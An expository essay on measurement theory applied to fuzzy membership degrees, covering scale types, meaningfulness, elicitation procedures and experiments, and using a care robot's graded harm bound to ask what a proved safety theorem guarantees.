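# What kind of number a membership degree is, and what a proved bound on harm guarantees

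## Membership degrees, scale types and meaningful statements

Fuzzy logic is a family of logical systems in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1, instead of only true or false. Its main use is for vague words such as "tall", "hot" or "harmful", and the number that shows how fully such a word applies to a case is the case's membership degree. People calculate with these degrees by taking the larger of two, multiplying them, averaging them or comparing them with a limit. Whether a calculation makes sense depends on what the degrees represent. They might show only that a word applies more fully to one case than to another. They might also show how much more fully, or how many times as fully, or they might have a unit that cannot be changed. Measurement theory, the study of how numbers represent things that are not numbers, sorts these possibilities into scale types.

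The sorting matters most when someone wants to rely on a proof. Engineers can use "harmful" as a fuzzy word in a machine's specification, then try to prove that nothing the machine can do, in a mathematical model of it, is harmful beyond a certain degree. A graded safety theorem is a proved bound of this kind, on a degree over everything a modelled system can do. Even when the proof is correct, readers may be unsure what the theorem rules out, because they have to know what the number in the bound stands for.

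### Membership functions

Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, began with classes that have no precise criteria of membership. Dogs and horses are animals and rocks are not, but Zadeh thought the status of starfish and bacteria was ambiguous, and the class of tall men has no exact boundary. An ordinary set cannot represent such a class, because every object is either in the set or out of it. Zadeh instead used a membership function, now usually written μ, which gives each object x a number μ(x) from 0 to 1, called its membership degree. An ordinary set is the special case in which μ takes only the values 0 and 1.

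One of the paper's examples is the class of real numbers much greater than 1. Zadeh gives 5 the degree 0.01, 10 the degree 0.2, 100 the degree 0.95 and 500 the degree 1, and calls the resulting description "precise, albeit subjective". It is precise because the function has an exact value for every number, and subjective because nothing obvious requires 10 to have the degree 0.2 rather than 0.25. A few pages later, Zadeh treats "much greater than" as a relation between two numbers and gives the pair of 100 and 1 the degree 1, not 0.95 as before. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument, and Zadeh probably meant the particular values only loosely.

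Membership degrees are not probabilities. Zadeh calls the notion "completely nonstatistical". It is unclear how far 10 counts as "much greater than 1" because the phrase has no sharp criterion, and more data about 10 would not help. A footnote allows the degrees to come from any suitable partially ordered set, a collection in which some elements rank above others but which need not have distances or sums. The interval from 0 to 1 is just a convenient choice. The definition therefore requires only an order, yet the same paper multiplies degrees and takes the absolute difference of two of them, and these operations require more than an order.

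Zadeh also points out that "belonging" loses its plain sense for a fuzzy set. To restore it, one can "agree", in Zadeh's word, on two levels. An object counts as belonging if its membership degree is at or above the upper level, as not belonging if it is at or below the lower level, and as indeterminate if it is in between. The definition includes no rule for choosing the levels.

"Harmful" is hard to specify for much the same reason as "tall". A sharp definition has to draw a line, say at a visible bruise, so a barely visible mark counts fully as harm and a slightly fainter one doesn't count at all. A membership function μ lets the writer of a specification postpone drawing this line or avoid it altogether. It can assign a bruise a higher degree than a bump while treating both as partial cases of harm, and because μ is a function, a proof can refer to it.

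Suppose the designers of a robot that helps a frail person out of bed distinguish five outcomes of an attempt. The harm degree of an outcome is its membership degree in the predicate "harmful". The designers choose the harm degrees in the first list below. A second team, working from the same ranking of the outcomes, chooses the square roots of those degrees, which are in the second list.

| Outcome | First list | Second list |
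|---|---|---|
| No contact | 0 | 0 |
| Startle | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Bump | 0.16 | 0.4 |
| Bruise | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Fracture | 1 | 1 |

A harm degree measures how clearly something counts as harmful, not how much harm it does. A fracture has degree 1 because it is clearly harmful, and a death would also have degree 1, though it is far worse. The two teams therefore need not disagree about how badly a bruise hurts or how long it takes to heal. They agree about the clear cases at both ends and the order of everything between, so it is not yet clear whether they disagree about anything.

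### Four scale types

Nobody can lay two cases of harmfulness end to end, as one can with two rods, and at one time that alone would have ruled out any serious use of the numbers. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years on whether human sensation can be measured, using a loudness scale as its test case. According to Narens and Luce (1986), in *Measurement*, a majority concluded in 1940 that psychology could have no fundamental measurement because it had no operation that behaves like addition. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied in defense of the loudness scale, which was partly Stevens's own work, and defined measurement as the assignment of numerals to objects or events according to rules. The useful question about any set of rules is how far one could change the numbers and still use them for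 the same purpose.

An admissible transformation replaces a measurement's numbers with others while keeping everything the measurement established. The class of all admissible transformations of a measurement is its scale type.

| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing map | hardness of minerals | order |
| Interval | ax + b, with a > 0 | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | order and ratios of differences |
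| Ratio | ax, with a > 0 | mass | ratios of values as well |
| Absolute | none but the identity | counting | the numbers themselves |

Mineralogists rank minerals by which one scratches which. Any numbers that rise with the ranking will do, so 1, 2, 3 is no better than 1, 50, 51. But numbers that only rank things can look as if they measure amounts. In *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, a paper on how researchers score search engines, Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) number the European categories for sparkling wine by their upper limits of sugar, so that extra brut gets 6 and brut gets 12. If the numbers only rank the categories, their squares, 36 and 144, work equally well, and "brut is twice as sweet" becomes "four times as sweet". "Twice" is tempting because grams of sugar per litre are on a ratio scale, and someone who reads ratios into the category numbers has switched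 from the ranking to that scale.

With temperature there is more to preserve. A thermometer fixes neither the zero nor the size of a degree, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C: in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and the ratio is 1.36. But the step from 10 to 20 °C equals the step from 20 to 30 °C, and it still does after conversion. For mass, the zero is no longer a matter of choice and only the unit is left open. Counting leaves nothing open. (Stevens put counting among the ratio scales. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, class it as absolute, since seven people in a room are seven whatever anyone decides about units, and later writers have mostly followed them.)

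These four types are the usual ones, but there are others. Suppes and Zinnes describe scales that fix only the order of the differences between values. On such a scale, one may replace 1, 2, 4, 8 with 1, 2, 5, 15 because the differences keep their order, even though no formula of the form ax + b turns the first sequence into the second.

The scale type of mass has been proved, and the proof is a model for establishing the type of other measurements. An equal-arm balance gives an ordering of objects (the heavier pan drops) and a way of combining them (put both in one pan). Helmholtz in 1887 and Hölder in 1901 stated conditions on the ordering and the combining, for instance that the grouping of three objects makes no difference. They showed that when the conditions hold, each object can be given a number so that heavier objects get larger numbers and the number of a combination is the sum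 of the numbers of its parts. This result is called a representation theorem. Its companion, a uniqueness theorem, shows that any two correct assignments differ only by a constant factor.

Luce and Suppes's *Representational Measurement Theory* shows the reason with a simple case. In a stock of objects that all balance one another, if one object has the number f(1), a pile of n must have n·f(1). Another assignment f* must give the same pile n·f*(1). The ratio of the two is f(1)/f*(1) for every pile, so the only free choice is the number given to the first object. When the balance can only rank the objects, the ratio need not be constant, because if f preserves the ranking, so does every strictly increasing function of f.

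A range from 0 to 1 does not by itself give membership degrees a fixed unit. Probabilities have the same range and are on an absolute scale, but Luce and Suppes show that the range is not the reason. In their finite case, judgements of which event is more likely, together with addition for events that exclude each other, give only a ratio scale, on which the certain event could as well have the number 50.1. Adding the notion of independent events, whose probabilities multiply, fixes the unit. The certain event is independent of itself, so its probability p must satisfy p = p × p, and since p is not 0, it must be 1. Membership degrees would need some similar additional structure to have a fixed unit.

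Agreement on the two ends helps, but how much depends on the scale type. If differences are meaningful, so that the admissible transformations have the form ax + b, then keeping 0 at 0 forces b = 0, keeping 1 at 1 forces a = 1, and every value in between is fixed. On the Celsius scale, for example, setting the freezing point of water at 0 and its boiling point at 100 fixes the number for every other temperature. If only order is meaningful, agreement on the ends does not fix any value in between. Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, take as the admissible transformations of a closed interval all the increasing functions that map it onto itself. These functions all keep the endpoints in place, but they can change the values between them, as the square root does on the interval from 0 to 1.

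### Meaningful statements

Scale types give a test of whether a sentence is meaningful. In *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, Suppes (1959) compares two claims about the sun. Any physicist will confirm the first, that the sun's mass is at least ten times that of the earth, without asking about units. The second is that the sun's mass is greater than 10⁶. Unless a unit is given, no observation or argument could establish whether this claim is true.

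Suppes and Zinnes define a numerical statement as meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every admissible transformation of the numbers in it. In their temperature example, "Today's maximum is 1.10 times yesterday's" is true in Fahrenheit when the readings are 110 and 100. The same readings in Celsius are 43.3 and 37.8, a ratio of about 1.15, so the statement is not meaningful. A statement about the ratio of two temperature differences is meaningful. With maxima of 60, 79 and 99 °F on successive days, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

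A meaningful statement can be false. Ferrante and colleagues remark that "A mouse weighs more than an elephant" is meaningful because it is false in both kilograms and pounds. A meaningless statement can still be intelligible, and adding "in Fahrenheit" to the claim about 1.10 makes it definitely true or false. Suppes and Zinnes argue that the resulting claim describes the weather relative to an arbitrary choice of scale. If the choice were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment would single out Fahrenheit over Celsius, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd.

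Failures of the test can be less obvious than this. Suppes imagines a psychologist whose test scores have only ordinal significance, and who divides each score by the subject's age to predict who is more intelligent. A child of 7 scores 3 and a child of 12 scores 7, which gives quotients of 0.43 and 0.58. Because only the order of the scores matters, the psychologist could equally have recorded the 3 as a 6 and left the 7 unchanged. The younger child's quotient would then be 0.86, which reverses the prediction even though both children gave the same answers as before. The long-running dispute over whether researchers may average ordinal scores arises from the same problem.

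Suppes and Zinnes themselves allow that invariance may be necessary but not sufficient for meaning, and Narens and Luce think it unclear when invariance is an adequate criterion. The case for using the definition anyway is fairly modest. Marcus-Roberts and Roberts, quoted by Ferrante and colleagues, want to keep conclusions about the world separate from "an accident of the particular scale of measurement used", and anyone who intends to act on a number has reason to want the same.

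Suppes showed that valid inference does not preserve meaningfulness. His example has two premises. The first is that there is only one object, and the second is that if two objects are identical, then one has mass 2 exactly when the other does. Both pass the test of invariance. Together they imply that if any object has mass 2, every object has mass 2. This conclusion fails the test. It is false in a world of two objects with masses 2 and 3, but it becomes true if a change of unit makes the masses 4 and 6, because no object then has mass 2. So a proof of a statement, even from premises that pass the test, is no evidence that the statement is meaningful.

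### What would make one list right

Each harm degree in the first care robot team's list is the square of the matching degree in the second team's list. Stevens writes that if a scale still serves its purpose when someone squares the values, "it is not even an interval scale." Whether the harm degrees meet that condition depends on what they are for. If they are meant to rank outcomes, both lists work, and so would 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 1.

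Choosing between the two lists requires information beyond the ranking. In the second list, the steps from no contact to startle, from startle to bump and from bump to bruise are all 0.2. In the first, they are 0.04, 0.12 and 0.20. So if there is a fact about whether bump to bruise is a larger step towards "harmful" than startle to bump, that fact is enough to rule out at least one list. A fact about ratios would also be enough, because a bruise is harmful to nine times the degree of a startle on the first list and to three times the degree on the second. Both lists could be wrong, since the true steps might match neither.

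We cannot tell from the numbers alone whether facts of this kind exist. Suppes and Zinnes insist that a list of values does not determine its own scale type; one must also know which relations among the outcomes the values are supposed to reflect. Narens and Luce make this complaint about Stevens, who asked people to assign numbers to sensations directly and treated the results as a ratio scale without a model of the judgements to show that they formed one. Fuzzy set theorists have recognised the same problem. *Measurement of membership functions and their acquisition* concludes that measurements of membership are ordinal or interval depending on whether the data satisfy the relevant axioms, and the later review *Measurement of Membership Functions* adds that different interpretations of a membership function call for different ways of obtaining one. The question about Fahrenheit therefore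 arises again for "harmful", and here it is not obvious whether any experiment, or any convention that people have reason to respect, could single out the first list over its square root.

According to the theorem, harm degree stays below 0.2 for everything the care robot can do in the model. If the square root is an admissible transformation, then for a robot that sometimes bumps people, the theorem can hold on the first list and fail on the second, with no change in what the robot does or in how anyone ranks the outcomes. If the square root is not admissible, some fact or convention about "harmful" favours one list over the other, and anyone who relies on the bound needs to know what that fact or convention is.

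## How the method of eliciting a degree fixes its scale

If some fact about "harmful" favours one care robot team's list over the other's, it should show in how people judge the outcomes, but only if someone asks them a question whose answer depends on that fact. If people say only which of two outcomes is more clearly harmful, no later arithmetic can recover how much more clearly harmful it is. Questions about gaps or ratios can yield more information. For each kind of question, axioms state how the answers must relate to one another, and representation and uniqueness theorems show what scale the answers support if they satisfy those axioms.

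### Comparing outcomes

"Is a bruise more harmful than a bump?" is easy to misread as asking which outcome does more harm. Harm degrees depend on whether the word "harmful" applies at least as fully to one outcome as to the other. A death does more harm than a fracture, but both have harm degree 1. The two readings probably give the same ranking of the care robot's five outcomes, but the rankings would differ if the designers added a worse injury.

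Sancho-Royo and Verdegay (1999), in *Methods for the Construction of Membership Functions*, require the answers to satisfy two axioms, connectedness and transitivity. Connectedness means that, of any two outcomes, "harmful" applies at least as fully to one as to the other. Transitivity means that if "harmful" applies at least as fully to a bruise as to a bump, and at least as fully to a bump as to a startle, then it applies at least as fully to a bruise as to a startle. When both axioms hold, there is a membership function that gives one outcome at least as high a degree as another exactly when people rank it at least as high. Any other such function is a strictly increasing transformation of the first, so the degrees are on an ordinal scale.

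For five outcomes, the designers can construct such a function by hand. They ask about all ten pairs, count how many others each outcome outranks and divide by four, which gives 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. This list is exactly as good as either team's. But if someone ranks bruise above bump, bump above startle and startle above bruise, no numbers can represent the ranking, because the degree of a startle would have to exceed itself. Connectedness can also fail, because a person may see no way to compare a fright with a small scratch, which is different from calling them equal.

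### Comparing gaps

A question about gaps compares two increases in how fully "harmful" applies. For example, is the increase from bump to bruise larger than the increase from startle to bump? The comparison involves four outcomes, or three if one appears in both gaps, as bump does here. Sancho-Royo and Verdegay give the axioms for answers to such questions, and together these axioms define an algebraic difference structure.

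| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Weak order | People can compare any two steps, and their comparisons are transitive. |
| Sign inversion | If one step is at least as large as another, reversing the direction of both steps reverses the comparison. |
| Weak monotonicity | If each of two consecutive steps is at least as large as its counterpart in another consecutive pair, the first pair combined is at least as large as the second pair combined. |
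| Solvability | Inside a larger step, some outcome marks off a step equal to a given smaller one, from either end. |
| Archimedean condition | A chain of equal steps, however small, covers any larger step after finitely many. |

If the answers obey all five, there is a membership function in which one difference in degree is at least as large as another exactly when people judge the matching step to be at least as large. The function is unique up to a change of the form ax + b with a > 0, so the degrees are on an interval scale.

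Suppose the designers describe enough intermediate outcomes to divide the range from no contact to a fracture into 25 steps that people judge equal, with a mark at the end of each step. If no contact has degree 0 and a fracture has degree 1, each step must be 0.04. An outcome level with the fourth mark has degree 0.16, and an outcome between the fourth and fifth marks has a degree between 0.16 and 0.20. Shorter steps would narrow that interval. Solvability guarantees that the intermediate outcomes exist, and the Archimedean condition guarantees that the steps reach a fracture. If people put a startle level with the first mark, a bump with the fourth and a bruise with the ninth, the degrees are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.36, and the first team's list is right.

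With only five outcomes, solvability usually fails and the answers may fix much less. Five outcomes have ten upward steps between them. All ten differ in size on the first team's list, so people who agree with that list give only inequalities, and the list 0, 0.10, 0.22, 0.46, 1 also satisfies them all. These people judge the step from no contact to bump smaller than the step from bump to bruise, and those two steps together smaller than the step from bruise to fracture. The two together therefore cover less than half the range, and a bump must have a degree below 0.25. The answers don't fix its degree any more exactly. They rule out the second team's list but don't settle whether a bump is below 0.2. Suppes and Zinnes describe this kind of scale, on which only the order of the differences is fixed.

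People who agree with the second team's list supply more information, because some of their judgements are equalities. They judge the three lower steps to be equal, and the step from bruise to fracture to be as large as two of the lower steps together. This divides the range into five equal parts, so once the ends are set at 0 and 1, the degrees can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.

Norwich and Türkşen (1984), in *A model for the measurement of membership*, proved an interval-scale result for domains that are order-dense, meaning that there is always a third case between any two. Heights are order-dense, so the result suits "tall". It is less clear what would correspond to height for "harmful". The designers could use the force of contact, which can be varied in small steps from a bump to a bruise, but a robot can also startle someone without touching them.

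A physical quantity such as force may help the designers find intermediate outcomes, but the degrees do not inherit its scale type. Marchant (2007) notes in *A Measurement-Theoretic Axiomatization of Trapezoidal Membership Functions* that in many applications people first measure an attribute such as height or weight, then use a formula to turn the measurement into a degree. Suppose the formula gives contact of up to 10 newtons degree 0, contact of 60 newtons or more degree 1, and forces in between degrees along a straight line. Then 20 newtons has degree 0.2 and 40 newtons has degree 0.6, so the force doubles while the degree triples. The straight line assumes that equal increases in force between 10 and 60 newtons are equal gaps in harm degree. Supporting that assumption requires judgements about gaps, which the force sensor cannot supply.

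Comparing every step with every other takes 45 questions for five outcomes, though some of the answers follow from the others. *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) used a modified pair-comparison procedure to find membership functions for words such as "doubtful" and "likely". *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases* (Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox, 1987) describes the procedure in a later experiment. A person saw a phrase and two spinners, each with a visible chance of landing on yellow, and moved an arrow towards the spinner that the phrase described better. The better the phrase fitted that spinner compared with the other, the further the person was supposed to move the arrow. The order of the arrow positions then gives the order of the steps, so five outcomes would need only ten such judgements.

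The instructions for this procedure may conflate confidence with the size of a difference. They said that the distance should reflect people's "confidence in that judgment", and then that a phrase fitting one spinner very much better called for a long move. But someone might be certain that "harmful" applies only slightly more fully to a startle than to no contact. If they moved the arrow far for that reason, they would be reporting their certainty. The answers might still satisfy all five axioms and yield an interval scale, but it would measure confidence instead of membership.

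The answers are also mathematically ambiguous. An ordering of pairs that fits the differences between one set of membership degrees also fits the ratios between another set, because taking exponentials turns differences into ratios and taking logarithms turns them back. On the second team's list, three equal steps of 0.2 lead up to a step of 0.4. The numbers 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1 represent the same judgements, with each equal step now a doubling and the last step a quadrupling. Rapoport and colleagues point out that the axioms alone do not determine which representation to use unless people order the pairs differently when asked about ratios than when asked about differences. Someone who has the second team's list in mind and understands both questions should order them differently. Startle to bump and bump to bruise are equal as differences, but the first doubles the degree and the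 second multiplies it by only 1.5.

### Estimating ratios

The designers could also ask directly how many times as fully "harmful" applies to a bruise as to a startle. Stevens had people estimate the ratios of their sensations in this way. *The measurement of membership by subjective ratio estimation* (Marchant, 2004) adapts the technique to membership degrees and gives conditions for determining the level of measurement.

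Dutta, García-Zamora and colleagues (2025), in *Building Interval Type-2 Fuzzy Membership Function*, restate one of Marchant's theorems. Write ρ(x|y) for the judged ratio of x's membership to y's. The theorem has two conditions:

- Reference independence: if x has at least as high a ratio as y when people compare both with z, the same holds when they compare both with any other reference w.
- The multiplicative property: ρ(x|z) = ρ(x|y) · ρ(y|z).

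When both hold, there is a membership function with μ(x)/μ(y) = ρ(x|y). One can compute it by choosing any reference w and dividing each ρ(x|w) by the largest of these ratios. Multiplying all the degrees by the same positive number would leave every ratio unchanged, so the judgements give a ratio scale, and the division only sets the highest degree to 1.

With a startle as the reference, someone might judge that "harmful" applies 4 times as fully to a bump, 9 times as fully to a bruise and 25 times as fully to a fracture. Dividing by 25 gives the first team's degrees, and ratios of 2, 3 and 5 would give the second team's. These three answers determine the degrees, and further answers test the multiplicative property. If someone answers 4 for a bump and 9 for a bruise, the property requires "harmful" to apply 2.25 times as fully to a bruise as to a bump, so an answer of 3 would violate it.

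"No contact" does not fit this scheme. If its degree is 0, its ratio to a startle is 0, and the multiplicative property would make the ratio of a bruise to a startle equal to some number times 0. The theorem avoids this by requiring every ratio to be positive. The designers therefore have to leave "no contact" out of the ratio questions and add its 0 afterwards, on other grounds.

It is also uncertain whether people have any such ratios in mind. "Nine times as painful" makes some sense, but it describes an amount of harm, and it is harder to say what it would mean for a word to apply nine times as fully. Stevens's method of scaling sensations may not work for membership degrees either. Gediga, Düntsch and Adams-Webber (2004) found in *On the direct scaling approach of eliciting aggregated fuzzy information* that his power law did not fit direct ratings of membership, perhaps because those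 ratings cannot go below 0 or above 1.

In Dutta and colleagues' method, a decision-maker places blank cards between neighbouring cases to show how far apart they are in membership. A gap with e cards counts as e + 1 units. An analyst sets the lowest case to 0, adds up the units and computes a table of ratios. The decision-maker replaces any ratio they object to. The analyst then finds the values and numbers of cards that best fit the revised table, and asks whether the decision-maker is satisfied with them. Finally, the analyst divides the values by the highest one to get degrees from 0 to 1.

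The care robot teams could have reached their lists this way. If the first team put 0, 2, 4 and 15 cards in the four gaps, the steps would be 1, 3, 5 and 16 units, and the running totals would be 0, 1, 4, 9 and 25. Dividing these totals by 25 gives the team's list. The second team would get its list by putting one card between bruise and fracture and none elsewhere.

The cards record differences, so the ratios depend on where the analyst puts the zero. Dutta and colleagues say the lowest case has a very small positive membership, but they set it to 0 because the amount is negligible. If the decision-maker for the second team's list thought "no contact" was one unit above zero, the same cards would give totals of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and a bruise would have twice the degree of a startle instead of three times. The decision-maker's check of the table gives the ratios some support beyond the cards,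 though probably less than if the decision-maker had produced them without first seeing the analyst's figures.

Dutta and colleagues also let a decision-maker give a range of cards for a gap, which produces a range of degrees. A fuzzy set that assigns such ranges is called an interval type-2 fuzzy set. If the first team thinks that anywhere from 9 to 15 cards belong between bruise and fracture, the total is 19 to 25 units, and a bump has a degree between 0.16 and about 0.21. Although the team is unsure only about the top of the scale, it can't tell whether a bump's degree is below 0.2.

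### Four positions on the scale type

Rapoport and colleagues recount that by 1987 theorists had defended all four of the usual scale types for membership degrees. Goguen (1969), in *The logic of inexact concepts*, allowed at most an ordinal scale. That suits Goguen's mathematics, in which degrees may come from many ordered structures besides the interval from 0 to 1, including some where distance has no meaning.

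Norwich and Türkşen argued for an interval scale. They held that membership has no natural zero, and nobody can add up cases of tallness as one adds up lengths. People can still compare differences between degrees of membership.

Saaty took membership to be on a ratio scale. His procedure builds a table of judged ratios, one for every pair of items, and derives the items' weights from the whole table. When the ratios are perfectly consistent, any single column gives the weights, up to a common factor. Someone who gets numbers from ratios this way will naturally treat the ratios between those numbers as meaningful.

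Thole, Zimmermann and Zysno claimed an absolute scale. They were studying whether the minimum or the product of two degrees is a suitable rule for "and", and a product is hard to test against observed degrees if the scale allows those degrees to shift. They saw the advantages of indirect methods, which infer degrees from comparisons, but thought no practical one gave more than an interval scale. That left direct ratings, though they knew response biases could distort them.

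Rapoport and colleagues reply that the scale type depends at least on the measurement procedure, and is not a property of membership itself. Extra assumptions, ideally testable ones, may justify a stronger scale. On this view, much of the disagreement disappears, because a theorist who collects rankings and one who collects ratios can both be right about their own numbers. *Measurement of membership functions and their acquisition* takes a similar view, but allows for random variation in people's answers.

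The reply also affects Norwich and Türkşen's own experiments, in which people saw a wooden figure of adjustable height and set a pointer on a line between "definitely not tall" and "definitely tall". Norwich and Türkşen reported that the algebraic-difference axioms held. Rapoport and colleagues object that those axioms concern comparisons of pairs, so the fact that they held does not validate a procedure in which people rate one figure at a time. The same objection would apply if the care robot's designers tested the axioms on gap judgements and then took their harm degrees from a questionnaire asking "How harmful is this, from 0 to 1?" The designers would have to show that the questionnaire ratings match the numbers derived from the gap judgements, up to a change of the form ax + b.

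But asking a more demanding question does not guarantee a stronger scale. People who have only a ranking in mind will still give ratios if pressed, and the conditions on ratios exist partly to catch this. Marchant's companion paper, *The measurement of membership by comparisons* (2004), which gives foundations for ordinal and interval measurement, also requires the technique to suit the structure of the knowledge being represented. People may only be able to rank things by how "harmful" they are, and no questionnaire can add structure that their knowledge lacks.

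The right method of elicitation also depends on what the degree is supposed to mean. In *Measurement of Membership Functions*, Bilgiç and Türkşen match methods to interpretations of the degree, which Sancho-Royo and Verdegay summarise as likelihood, statistical intervals, similarity, utility and measurement. For example, if a harm degree is the share of people who would call an outcome harmful, the designers should count people, and the count provides the unit. The three questions above suit the measurement interpretation, on which a degree records how harmful one outcome is compared with others.

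### What the two ends fix

Two fixed points determine every other value on an interval scale. Harm degrees on such a scale would therefore become absolute if the absence of contact had to have degree 0 and a fracture had to have degree 1, but not if those values were chosen by convention.

For Wallsten and colleagues, a probability has degree 0 if it is not in the concept at all and degree 1 if it is definitely in it. If the ends of the scale have these meanings, giving a fracture the degree 0.8 would be a mistake about "harmful", just as counting seven people as six would be a mistake. Rapoport and colleagues instead scale their data so that each function has "an arbitrary maximum of 1", which means that 1 marks whichever case came out highest.

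The two uses of 1 give different results when the list of outcomes changes. Suppose the first team learns that its robot is too weak to break a bone and removes fracture from the list. If 1 only labels the most harmful outcome on the list, a bruise now has degree 1 and a bump rises from 0.16 to 0.44, even though the team's opinion of bumps hasn't changed. If 1 means that an outcome is clearly harmful, the bruise stays at 0.36 and no outcome on the list has degree 1.

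There is more reason to give fixed numbers to the clear cases of "harmful", if there are any, than to the reference points of the Celsius scale. In a clear case the word applies completely or not at all, and it can't apply more than completely to any outcome. Celsius is still an interval scale even though it has reference points, the freezing and boiling of water, but water is only a convenient choice. Another substance would have served, and temperatures continue above water's boiling point.

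Even someone who rejects the argument can keep part of its conclusion. On any interval scale, the ratio of two differences stays the same under every admissible transformation. On the first team's list, the difference between no contact and a bump, divided by the difference between no contact and a fracture, is 0.16. Read as this ratio, "a bump has degree 0.16" is meaningful whether or not the ends are special, but it describes three outcomes, so anyone who quotes the number has to say which outcomes are at the ends. Norwich and Türkşen proposed replacing the membership function in calculations with a function derived from it that is on an absolute scale. A ratio of this kind is one example.

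Fixing the top degree at 1 narrows the possible scales less when the representation uses only the order of ratios. Rapoport and colleagues note that its numbers are unique only up to a power transformation, and every power of 1 is 1. The numbers 1/32, 1/16, 1/8, 1/4 and 1 and their squares therefore represent the judgements equally well, so a bump may have degree 1/8 or 1/64. For Marchant's ratio scale, people state the size of each ratio, so a single real clear case at 1 is enough to make the scale absolute.

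The lower end has caused more dispute. Norwich and Türkşen argued that if membership had a natural zero, there would be an exact point where cases stop having degree 0 and begin to belong slightly, and another where they reach 1. A person who is not sure precisely what "tall" means cannot draw such lines, so assuming they exist contradicts the vagueness that fuzzy sets were meant to capture.

Rapoport and colleagues answer that this treats people as if they gave the same reply every time. Psychologists face a similar difficulty in finding the faintest sound a person can hear, since the person hears a given faint sound on some trials and misses it on others, so they determine the threshold statistically. One could likewise ask someone repeatedly at what force a touch begins to be harmful, and take the mean. Norwich and Türkşen had already proposed averaging repeated answers to address a related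 worry, that an imprecise degree would need a fuzzy degree of its own, which would need another, and so on without end. They argued that the variation in the answers already contains all of the person's uncertainty. Rapoport and colleagues see no reason why an average should be good enough for a degree but not for a boundary. They add that how much answers vary is a separate question from what scale they are on.

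The statistical reply provides a way to estimate a boundary if one exists, but it does not establish that one exists, because averaging several arbitrary choices also produces a precise number. The argument about the ends does not depend on a boundary, however. One clear case at each end gives two known points, which are enough to fix a and b. Someone can be sure that the absence of contact is harmless and that a fracture is harmful without knowing where between them harm begins. Norwich and Türkşen's objection is to exact lines, so it does not affect these clear cases.

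The argument needs people to treat all clear harms as equal, and all clearly harmless cases as equal, when they compare gaps. A fracture and a death both have degree 1, so the gap between them has to be zero. The gap between no contact and a handshake also has to be zero, if a handshake is clearly harmless. The designers can test this by asking whether the step from fracture to death is larger than the step from startle to bump. Many people would probably say that it is much larger. If they do, they are comparing amounts of harm, and 1 on the scale their answers support is just the value assigned to the worst outcome the designers happened to list.

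## What experiments on human and machine ratings have found

Experiments can test whether people's judgements obey the axioms for gaps or ratios, but none of the main experiments measured harm. Psychologists have mostly studied words such as "likely", partly because a researcher can show an exact probability on a screen, which is hard to do with a harm. The results are still relevant to harm degrees because anyone who wants a number for "harmful" has to ask people similar questions.

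### Three procedures for the same words

Rapoport and colleagues recruited 20 graduate students, all native English speakers, at the University of North Carolina. Each person judged five of 13 phrases. Everyone judged "possible", ten people judged each of the words "probable", "improbable", "likely" and "unlikely", and five judged each phrase formed by putting "very" or "rather" before one of those four words. After a practice session with other phrases, each person came back for two more sessions, usually a day or two apart.

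Each phrase came with six spinners, whose chances of landing on yellow rose in steps of nine percentage points, from 5% to 50% for the low phrases, from 50% to 95% for the high ones and from 32% to 77% for "possible".

In direct rating, a person saw one spinner and moved an arrow along a line to show how well the phrase described it. Each session had 60 ratings, two for every combination of phrase and spinner. Pair comparison used two spinners at a time, and its 75 judgements covered every pair once for each phrase. In ranking, all six spinners appeared together. The person picked the one the phrase described best, it disappeared, and they picked again from the rest. Half the people started with direct rating and half with pair comparison, and they swapped the order in the next session. Ranking always came last.

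Direct rating is the quickest method, but it does little to help the researcher detect a bad scale. If a set of pair comparisons contradicts itself, the researcher knows that no membership function represents it. Six separate arrow positions would not reveal an uneven scale, because they cannot contradict one another.

### Differences or ratios

The same ordering of pairs fits both differences and ratios, so testing the axioms cannot show which of the two a person was judging. Rapoport and colleagues used the exact positions of the arrow to try to determine this.

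If the line is numbered from 0 at one spinner to 1 at the other, 0.5 means the phrase fits both equally well. Someone might put the arrow at 0.75 in favour of spinner A over spinner B, and again at 0.75 for B over C. The difference model treats each answer as a difference of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The two differences add up to 1, so the arrow for A over C should go to the end of the line. The ratio model treats each answer as a ratio of 0.75/0.25 = 3. The ratios multiply to 9, so the arrow should go to 0.9. Both models put this third arrow further out than the first two, so the order of the arrows can't distinguish the models, but they predict different positions for the third.

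The difference model predicted the arrows' positions better than the ratio model did. Averaged over five groups of phrases, the correlation between predicted and actual positions was about 0.75 in the first session and 0.81 in the second for the difference model, against 0.68 and 0.73 for the ratio model. (The paper's own overall means are somewhat different but are also higher for the difference model.) The difference model had the higher correlation in nine of the ten comparisons, and in the tenth it was lower by only 0.01. In the earlier experiments of Wallsten and colleagues, the two models had fitted about equally well, probably because the chances were closer together and the predictions could not differ as much.

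This is decent evidence that people were judging differences, but only if they moved the arrow in the way the models describe. Someone might think that a phrase fits A three times as well as B and nine times as well as C, and move the arrow twice as far from the centre for nine as for three. The difference model would fit that person perfectly even though they were thinking in ratios. The ratio is infinite at the end of the line, so the researchers replaced a position of 1 with 0.9975, which makes the ratio 399. Since the instructions told people to go to the end when a phrase fitted one spinner very much better, a few such answers could also have spoiled the ratio model's fit.

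Rapoport and colleagues did not test the axioms on their own data. They relied on Wallsten and colleagues, who had found the axioms well satisfied in two experiments with the same kind of comparison. So the claim that the 1987 degrees are on an interval scale depends on Rapoport's participants having behaved like Wallsten's.

In a second task in the earlier study, people saw one chance and judged how much better one phrase described it than another. The degrees from the first task predicted these answers satisfactorily. The axioms for a single phrase don't require this, because they let each phrase have its own zero and unit. The result is therefore some evidence that a person's degrees for different phrases can be compared.

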